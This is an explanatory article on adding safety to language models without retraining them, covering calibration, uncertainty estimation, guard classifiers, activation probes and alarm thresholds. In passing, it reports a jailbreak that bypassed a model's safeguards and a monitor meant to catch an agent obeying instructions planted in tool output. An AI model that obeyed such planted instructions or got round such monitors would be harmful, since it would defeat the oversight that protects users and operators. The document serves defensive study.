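# Adding safety properties to deployed AI models without retraining them

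## What it means to add safety to a model whose weights stay fixed

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. Developers set these by training the model on an enormous body of text, using an optimisation procedure that repeatedly compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. They also make models safer by continuing to train them on examples of refusals and well-judged answers. Post-deployment safety methods instead keep the trained model's weights fixed, or "frozen", and work on what surrounds the model or on the numbers that pass through it. An operator can rescale the model's stated confidence, estimate its uncertainty, put a statistical bound on its errors, screen its inputs and outputs, or read and shift its internal state.

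Commercial products already depend on adding safety to a model without changing its weights. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, for general use, had much stronger safeguards, including separate classifiers that block dangerous requests.

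### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks a deployed assistant to find and fix the security holes in a file. The software around the model puts the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, before the request. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates every vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation.

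From the last token's final activation the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there are only two candidate tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. When the assistant works as an agent, some of the finished text consists of commands that the surrounding software carries out, such as editing a file, running a test or sending a message.

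Safety measures can be added at each of these points. A text guard, a separate classifier, can read the prompt and block it. An activation probe can check the vectors between layers for signs of harm, and a steering vector can push them in a chosen direction. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant to correct the model's confidence. Another text guard can check the finished answer, or a conformal wrapper can replace it with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The software can also ask a human for approval before an action. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) sort a large literature in a similar way, by whether a method acts before, during or after token selection.

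### Why operators act after training

Avoiding the expense of fine-tuning is the most obvious reason to keep a model's weights fixed, though not the best one. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It takes computing power and good data, it can overwrite what the model learned earlier, and a firm that rents a proprietary model cannot do it without access to the weights. Pan and colleagues give all of these as reasons to avoid fine-tuning, though they concede that newer techniques have weakened the objection about computing power. With a LoRA adapter, for instance, a developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of low-rank matrices that add to them, but still needs good data and access to the model.

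Training can also unintentionally weaken a model's existing safety. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, trained LoRA adapters for four open models on harmless material such as mathematics, code and medical text. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and subject, the average refusal rate for harmful requests across seven benchmarks fell after training. In the worst case, a Llama model with about three billion parameters went from refusing 78% of harmful requests to 14% after training on code. An operator who retrains a model to fix one fault therefore has to test everything else again.

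Sometimes there is no time to retrain a model. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government applied export controls to it because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access and, by the end of the month, had trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one, and the system sends blocked requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8.

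A change of policy can prompt the same kind of repair. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules, and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

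The weakness of all such repairs is that the dangerous capability stays in the weights. If a user gets past the classifier, the remaining protections are the refusal behaviour the model learned in training and whatever misuse the company catches when it later reviews usage. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to these bypasses, known as jailbreaks.

### What counts as leaving the weights alone

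A method counts as avoiding retraining if it doesn't train the deployed model's own weights further. It can still train something small alongside them. For example, text guards and activation probes have to be trained, and even temperature scaling fits one number to data.

Besides writing an ordinary system prompt, developers can keep the weights fixed and add a learned prefix, a short run of artificial token vectors that the software places in front of every prompt. In *Patching LLM Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a prefix of 50 such vectors, which adds 0.003% to the number of parameters in Llama-2-7B. Their optimiser traced errors back through the whole model but adjusted only the prefix. On Llama3-8B, the prefix cut toxic output substantially, while the written instruction "Generate safe responses" gave marginal gains.

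LoRA adapters are harder to classify because they leave the original weights unchanged. It makes more sense to count them as fine-tuning, and so as a change to the model, though this is partly a matter of convention. An adapter changes what the layers compute from a given input, while a prefix changes only the input. An operator can also permanently add the adapter's matrices to the weights.

The real border case is a weight edit that someone computes directly, by a formula. Seth and colleagues describe a family of these. Take a safety-trained model and its untrained counterpart, subtract the weights of one from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the model that needs repair:

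θ_new = θ_old + α (θ_aligned − θ_base)

The edit takes seconds and runs no optimiser, although somebody had to train the aligned model first. It still produces a new set of weights, with the risks that brings. Seth and colleagues tried the edit on a medical assistant that refused 57.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. With α at 0.2, the refusal rate rose to 72% and the score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 50.6% to 50%. In a separate run at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. So although an edit like this is as easy to apply as an add-on, an operator should test the result as a new model.

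The same goes for quantisation, which stores weights or activations at lower numerical precision to make a model cheaper to run. It need not involve training, but it changes the weights or activations, so a probe or threshold chosen for the original model may no longer be suitable.

### What access each method needs

Security researchers distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines a black-box user as one who can send inputs and study outputs. A grey-box user also sees some of the inner workings, and a white-box user has full access, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list for outside evaluators, but puts both logits and activations under grey-box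 access. That grouping is too coarse for choosing a safety method, because temperature scaling needs only logits and a probe needs activations. It helps to split access into four levels, each including the ones above it.

| Access | What the operator can use | Methods it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and responses | System prompts, text guards, conformal wrappers that score finished answers |
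| Logits | The model's scores for possible tokens | Temperature scaling, conformal wrappers built on the model's own probabilities |
| Activations | The vectors inside the layers | Activation probes; steering vectors, if the operator can also change the vectors |
| Weights, gradients and data | The full model, the direction in which each weight would have to move to reduce an error, and training examples | Laplace approximations, learned prefixes, direct weight edits |

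A Laplace approximation is in the bottom row because it estimates uncertainty from how sharply the training error rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Customers of the leading companies are often in the top row of the table. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells them to remove any request for log-probabilities (the logarithms of the softmax outputs) whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be turned off, so customers cannot rescale its token probabilities. OpenAI has the whole model and runs its own monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Companies have a reason to be careful about sharing log-probabilities, because an outsider can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, an operator has everything in the table except, usually,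 the original training data.

### Four kinds of assurance

An operator's access to a model determines which methods they can use. How far to trust a method depends on the evidence for it, and the word "guarantee" has very different meanings in this literature.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set, for example "the classifier will flag every activation in this region". Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove exactly this for three toxicity classifiers that they had trained. The last step of such a classifier multiplies each entry of the final activation by a learned weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Kezins and colleagues drew a box around the activations of known toxic prompts, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each entry. The lowest total anywhere in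 the box is then

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If even z_min clears the threshold, so does every other point in the box. In Kezins and colleagues' tests it never did, whether they used one large box or several small ones, so all three classifiers would have let some points through. Those points are activation vectors, and the researchers could not recover any prompts that would produce them, which makes the finding less alarming. Even a successful proof would have applied only to points inside the box, and the largest classifier's single box contained only 23% of new toxic examples.

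A finite-sample statistical guarantee uses a limited number of calibration examples to bound how often errors happen. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an example in which a monitor scores 59 independent harmless tasks and the alarm sounds only for scores above the highest of these. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of future harmless tasks will then set off the alarm. If q is the score that exactly 5% of harmless tasks exceed, the threshold falls below q only when all 59 examples do, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. The bound requires future tasks to come from the same distribution as the 59, and it doesn't cover how many harmful tasks the monitor will catch. *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal prediction, a related family of methods, to bound the risk of unsafe output from both open and closed models.

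Some theorems hold only for an approximation of the system, or only in the limit of unlimited data. *BarrierSteer* (2026) adjusts activations with control barrier functions, a standard tool for keeping a system inside a safe region. The mathematics is sound for any region the designer specifies, but this region comes from a classifier trained on finite data, and later layers can still turn an activation inside it into unsafe text. *BarrierSteer* explicitly disclaims a worst-case guarantee.

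Measured performance is a count of what happened in a test. Anthropic's figure of over 99%, for example, applies only to the bypass in the Amazon report. Measurement is logically the weakest of the four, but a good test on realistic traffic can be more useful to an operator than a proof about a region where few real prompts fall.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Results for guards and probes are calculated from four counts. Suppose a detector scores 10,100 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and flags every request that scores above a threshold.

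| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 1%. Together, these rates are the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold can increase both rates but cannot reduce either. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses "calibrated" to refer to these two rates, not to calibrated confidence, where answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

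AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. The table isn't enough to calculate it. Of the million pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the detector ranked 792,000 correctly, flagging only the harmful request, and 2,000 incorrectly, flagging only the harmless one. In the remaining pairs, either request could have the higher score, so the AUROC could be anywhere between 0.79 and 0.998.

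Nor does a high AUROC ensure a useful operating point. Gao tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that detected 64% of the cases it should have when its threshold allowed for 5% false alarms. Another monitor watched for an AI agent about to obey malicious instructions planted in the output of its tools. It had an AUROC of 0.922, and at a 5% budget it detected none of 38 cases. (Gao had set 40 cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion.)

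Even the operating point doesn't show how often a flag is correct. In the table, 80 of the 180 flags are correct, or 44%. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the same detector would flag 8 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports the same pattern for tools that assess people's risk of violence. At an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of flags are correct when half the people go on to commit violence, and roughly 10% when 3% do.

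For agents, a monitor's false-positive rate can be counted per check or per task, and the two differ because a long task gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks sets off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who can review only 5% of such tasks needs a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per check.

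## Correcting stated confidence with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way for an operator to correct a frozen model's confidence. It divides the model's logits by a single number, T, chosen so that the resulting probabilities better match how often the model is right. This changes the model's confidence in its preferred answer but not the answer itself. The correction matters when software uses that confidence to decide whether to act on an answer or pass the case to a person.

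### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A finite test can't check this at every p, because it may contain only one answer with a confidence of exactly 0.8137. Researchers therefore group answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare accuracy with average confidence inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers |Bₘ| in each bin:

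ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose one bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 48 (80%) are right, and another holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.65, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

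The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

Relying on ECE alone is risky. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. A second model, equally accurate, gives 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.1 to all its wrong ones. Its ECE is worse, at 0.1, but its Brier score is 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the first model. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models that grade other models' work, prioritizes the Brier score and log loss over ECE to avoid overrating constant predictors like the first model. It also warns that ECE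 with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on where the bins fall.

### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of questions with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Run the frozen model on each question and save its logits.
3. Find the T that gives the known answers the highest total log-probability.
4. From then on, divide every new set of logits by T before applying softmax.

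In symbols, with yₖ as the right answer to question k, the operator computes

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and chooses the T > 0 that minimises −(1/n) Σₖ log p(yₖ; T), the log loss.

Suppose a model gives three possible answers the logits 4, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. The first answer is the most likely at both temperatures. Suppose the calibration set contains four questions with these same logits, and the first answer is right for three of them and the second is right for the other. The average log loss is 0.816 at T = 1 and 0.681 at T = 2, because the softer probabilities reduce the penalty for the one confident mistake. The loss is lowest at a T of about 1.77, where the top confidence is 0.78, close to the actual accuracy of 75%.

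T is easy to find because the loss is a convex function of 1/T, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows. The loss has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one calibration question wrong. If the model gets everything right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit pushes confidence towards 100%. With a small calibration set, that could happen by luck and leave the model more overconfident than before. One remedy is to require T to be at least 1. The paper also shows that log-probabilities work as well as logits, since the two differ only by a constant that softmax cancels.

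Chat software uses the same formula for a different purpose. Its temperature setting controls how randomly the sampler picks each token, so it changes the model's text. A calibration temperature changes only the confidence that the operator reads off. In one experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.0, and converted its logits into confidences at a temperature of 3.3. They picked 3.3 by minimising ECE instead of log loss. Sampling at 3.3 would have risked invalid output. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), no model gave valid output more than 30% of the time at a sampling temperature of 3.

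### What a temperature cannot change

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, which preserves their order. Softmax also preserves the order, because the exponential function is increasing and every term is then divided by the same total. The top answer is therefore the same for any positive T, and accuracy doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits with this property.

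If there are only two possible answers, the order of the questions is fixed too. Let d be the gap between the two logits. The confidence in the preferred answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

A question with a bigger gap has higher confidence at every T, so changing T doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence. The AUROC, here the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, is therefore the same before and after scaling. A reviewer who checks the least confident tenth of cases will also see the same cases.

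This second result doesn't carry over to three or more answers, because confidence then depends on several gaps between logits. A question with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a top confidence of 0.91 at T = 1 and 0.69 at T = 2. For a question with logits of 2, 0 and −10, the values are 0.88 and 0.73, so the first question has the higher confidence at T = 1 and the second has it at T = 2.

### Overconfidence in image classifiers and chat models

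Mattei and Loureiro trace the formula to a 1958 calibration test by the statistician D. R. Cox, but Guo and colleagues made it standard in machine learning. They found that the deep image classifiers of the 2010s were more accurate than older networks but much worse calibrated. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence, and this higher confidence carries over to new images that it misclassifies. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, fitting a single temperature reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

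After learning to predict text, a language model is usually fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the further training that makes it an assistant also makes it overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On average, the chat versions in their normal chat format were almost 5 percentage points more accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.158 higher. For the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 49% to 58% while ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

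Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer, has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes overconfidence partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes a confident guess the better strategy. More training can improve calibration again, but it changes the model's weights. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning of a small Qwen model, against 0.135 after further reinforcement learning.

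Temperature scaling can correct much of a model's overconfidence without retraining it. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) used six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless. All six were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. These are high compared with the temperatures fitted for ordinary question answering in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), which ranged from 1.0 to 2.4. Hu fitted each model's temperature on half of the items and tested it on the rest, where expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. Llama-3.1-8B, which needed the temperature of 9.0, wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content, and rescaling did not change that rate.

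Sometimes the logits contain too little information for rescaling to help. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes models that put nearly all the probability on one answer token, by such wide margins that the differences between margins are mostly noise. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test that asked 12 models whether one variable directly causes another. Confidence computed from the logits was often close to 1.0 whether the answer was right or wrong.

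### Rescaling spoken confidence

An operator who can't get logits or log-probabilities can still ask the model to write down its confidence, and then rescale that number. The trick is to treat the stated confidence s as the probability of "correct" in a two-way choice between correct and incorrect. The logarithm of the odds, log(s/(1 − s)), then takes the place of the logit:

s_T = σ((1/T) × log(s/(1 − s))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

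With T = 2, a stated 90% becomes 75%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies the same formula to confidence estimates for AI agents' work.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with verifiable rewards and tested it on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. It got a little under 60% right, and its stated confidences ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. The best T was about 47.9, which compressed that range to roughly 0.50 to 0.62.

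The fitted T of 47.9 is less meaningful than it looks because it depends on where the calculation caps stated confidence. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so it has to be capped just below 1. The upper end of 0.62 after correction implies a cap at log-odds of about 23. With a cap at a confidence of 0.999, a T of about 14 would give the same upper end. The narrow range of corrected confidence is a better sign of how little information the stated confidence carried.

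Luo and colleagues wanted the model to answer only those questions on which it would be at least 75% accurate. No confidence threshold achieved this on their validation questions, since even answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 were right only 66.6% of the time. Rescaling could not help, because it did not change how the answers ranked by confidence. But if an operator's software acted on any answer above 0.75, it would have accepted every answer marked 0.8 or higher before rescaling and none afterwards. To get a usable ranking, Luo and colleagues had to retrain the model with a reward for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The retrained model was 78.9% accurate on the test questions it answered, which were only 3% of the total.

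Evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence is better than logits. In Hu's moderation test, stated confidence was better calibrated for all six models, but logits were better at ranking likely errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found stated percentages very poorly calibrated in chat models, with ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71, though they asked about all four options for each question, not just the model's choice. Presenting an answer as the user's suggestion instead of the model's own lowered the average stated percentage by 18 points and ECE by 0.18.

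### Richer corrections

Temperature scaling corrects every case with a single T, and several other methods are more flexible. Platt scaling, for two-class problems, fits a slope and an offset, σ(az + b). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. The offset can move the boundary between the classes, so Platt scaling could in principle make a moderation model that flags too much flag less, which no temperature can do. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and input-dependent methods use a small network to choose a separate T for each case.

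*Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Zhao, Zhan and Shen, 2026) compares these methods on image classifiers and adds one that passes every logit through the same learned curve. The results below are for 5,000 calibration images. CIFAR-10 has ten categories and ImageNet has a thousand.

| Correction | Can the top answer change? | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet |
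|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3.09% | 12.83% |
| Temperature scaling | No | 1.69% | 2.77% |
| Input-dependent temperature | No | 0.69% | 2.66% |
| Isotonic regression | Yes | 1.03% | 6.84% |
| Vector scaling | Yes | 0.91% | 10.94% |
| Zhao and colleagues' shared curve | Not in their tests | 0.60% | 0.39% |

More flexible methods need more data. A calibration set of only 500 ImageNet images has no example of at least half of the thousand categories. With that set, vector scaling produced an ECE of 43.44% and isotonic regression 33.46%, both far worse than the uncorrected model. A single temperature is the safer choice for an operator with a few hundred labelled cases.

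### Deciding when to hand over to a person

Calibration becomes a safety property when something acts on the number. Suppose a wrong answer costs C, a human review costs c, and the reviewer always gets it right. Acting on an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so the software should act only if

p > 1 − c/C

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold for skipping review is a confidence of 0.95. If the model is overconfident, answers marked 0.95 might be right only 75% of the time, so 25% of them would be wrong instead of the expected 5%. Fitting a temperature on similar cases can correct this.

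Temperature scaling doesn't help if the operator sends the least confident half of the cases to reviewers, because only the ranking of cases matters. When Hu tested this policy, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the remaining cases fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo-2-7B's was still 24.7%, although it had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for choosing which answers to trust, and they are right as far as ranking goes. An operator can also set a threshold on the raw score by measuring error rates directly. This is close to what a conformal wrapper does, and rescaling first can change the wrapper's answer sets. The advantage of a calibrated probability is that it still makes sense when costs change or a person has to read it.

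### Subgroups and unfamiliar inputs

A model can be perfectly calibrated on average but badly overconfident for some of its users. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.8. If 900 are to questions in English and 756 of those (84%) are right, while 100 are to questions in Welsh and only 44 of those are right, then 800 of the 1,000 answers are right and the ECE is zero. Yet Welsh speakers get answers that are right 44% of the time with a stated confidence of 80%. No single T can fix this, because all the answers start with the same confidence and will still share the same confidence after scaling.

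Hu found that, on real data, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. This comparison needs some care because it sorts items by their true label, which an operator doesn't know in advance, and because even a well-calibrated model would show some gap. Operators learn more from checking groups they can recognise beforehand, such as those defined by language, subject or type of customer. Hu did not break the results down by dialect or social group.

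Using one "correct" label per example can also hide miscalibration on questions that have no single right answer, because the people who label them disagree. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted temperatures on such labels and then compared the probabilities with the full spread of human opinion. The two still differed in all nine configurations, but the models were small, with at most 340 million parameters.

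Unfamiliar inputs are probably the bigger danger, because temperature scaling relies on future questions resembling the calibration set. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a temperature fitted in one domain often fails in another, so a general-purpose assistant has no single correct T. Even training a model to be calibrated doesn't remove the problem. Luo and colleagues tested a model trained on questions that require combining facts from several passages, with a penalty for miscalibrated confidence. Its ECE was 0.03 on held-out questions of that kind but 0.40 on a test of common sense, where it must have been underconfident because it got most questions right. On obscure factual questions, its ECE was 0.36 and only about 11% of its answers were correct, so it was heavily overconfident. An operator therefore needs labelled examples from each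 kind of traffic the system will handle, and needs new ones to refit T whenever the model changes.

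## Estimating uncertainty with a Laplace approximation

A Laplace approximation reduces a model's confidence more when an answer depends on weights that the training data constrain only loosely. Temperature scaling divides the logits by the same number for every question, however closely the question resembles the training data.

### One good setting among many

Training ends with one setting of the weights, but many other settings would fit the training data about as well. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) samples three such settings for a network that classifies faults in electricity supply. All three correctly recognised a signal that contained both flicker and a dip in voltage, but blanking out parts of the signal showed that they relied on different parts of it. On a less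 clear-cut signal, settings like these could give different answers.

Disagreement of this kind is uncertainty about the weights, or epistemic uncertainty, and more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, would remain. If people split evenly over whether a message is a threat, even a perfect model would give it a probability of 0.5.

A single probability can't distinguish the two. Suppose two equally good settings both give a message a 0.5 probability of being a threat. For another message, one setting gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is 0.5 both times. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, separates the cases:

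entropy of the average = average entropy of each setting + disagreement between settings

The left side is 1 bit for both messages. For the first, all of it comes from the individual settings' own entropy, so the disagreement is zero. For the second, each setting's own entropy is 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. An operator can reduce this disagreement by labelling more messages like the second one, but more labels won't reduce the uncertainty about the first.

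### From curvature to a Gaussian

The method starts from Bayes' rule. Let θ stand for all the weights and D for the training data. Then

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The left side, the posterior, shows how plausible each setting is after training. The prior p(θ) is usually a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ for every weight. Taking minus the logarithm of the right side, and dropping constants, gives

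L(θ) = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The first term is the ordinary training loss, summed over examples, and the second penalises large weights. Suppose training found a minimum of L at θ̂. The slope there is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion has no linear term:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and it measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so

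p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ̂, H⁻¹)

With one weight and a curvature of 100, the variance is 0.01, so the weight could plausibly move by about 0.1. With a curvature of 4, it could move by about 0.5. Each training example tends to add curvature, which narrows the Gaussian. In directions that no example constrains, the variance stays at the prior's 1/λ.

This Gaussian describes only the neighbourhood of one trained solution. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) says the Gaussian assumption limits the method's quality. The derivation also needs θ̂ to be a minimum of L. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) uses the pretrained weights instead, as is common. Treating those weights as a minimum is a big assumption for a chat assistant, because developers train it in several stages with different objectives, and its final weights may not minimise any of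 them.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) notes that the estimated uncertainty can also depend on which weights a network uses to represent its function. In some networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. With a prior that treats all weights alike, the Laplace approximation will still give the two versions different uncertainties.

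### Averaging the predictions

To get a probability for a new input x, the method averages over the plausible weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The obvious way to estimate this integral is to draw many sets of weights from the Gaussian, run the model with each and average the results. In practice this often gives poor predictions. The usual remedy is to replace the model with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

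f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂)

Here f is the function that computes the logits, and J is the matrix of their gradients with respect to the weights. The logits then have a Gaussian distribution too, with mean f(x, θ̂) and covariance J H⁻¹ Jᵀ. The variance is high for inputs whose logits depend strongly on weights that the training data constrained only weakly.

For a yes-or-no question there is only one logit. If it has mean m and variance s², a standard approximation based on the probit function gives

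p(yes) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)), where σ, as before, turns a logit into a probability

For a logit with a mean of 4, ignoring the variance gives a probability of σ(4) = 0.982. If the variance is 10, dividing the logit by √4.93 = 2.22 reduces it to 1.80 and the probability to about 0.858. If the variance is only 0.1, the probability is 0.981, almost unchanged.

In effect, the first input gets a temperature of 2.22 and the second a temperature of 1.02. The formula never moves a probability across 0.5, so the answers stay the same. Unlike a single temperature, it can change which yes-or-no answers the model is least sure of, and so which ones a reviewer sees. With more than two answers, an operator can draw logits from their Gaussian and average the softmax probabilities, which can occasionally change the top answer.

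### Making it affordable

For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian has seven billion rows and seven billion columns, too many entries for any computer to store. Every practical version of the Laplace approximation therefore uses shortcuts, often several at once.

| Shortcut | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix | Replaces second derivatives with products of first derivatives, averaged over the model's own predicted answers | The part of the curvature that comes from the network bending as its weights move |
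| Diagonal | Keeps one variance per weight | All correlations between weights |
| Kronecker factors | Describes each layer by two smaller matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs | Correlations between layers, and some within them |
| Last layer only | Treats all earlier layers as certain | Doubt about whether the model represents the input properly |
| LoRA adapter only | Treats the original model as certain | Doubt about anything learned before fine-tuning |

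The Fisher matrix is

F = Σₙ E[∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ) ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model's own predictions

The Fisher matrix F can't have negative curvature, so F + λI can always be inverted to give a valid covariance. A Hessian can have negative curvature when training stops short of a minimum. Approximating each layer's Fisher block as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices saves storage and keeps many of the correlations within the layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method for language models, which combines the Fisher matrix, Kronecker factors and a LoRA adapter.

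### Confidence far from the training data

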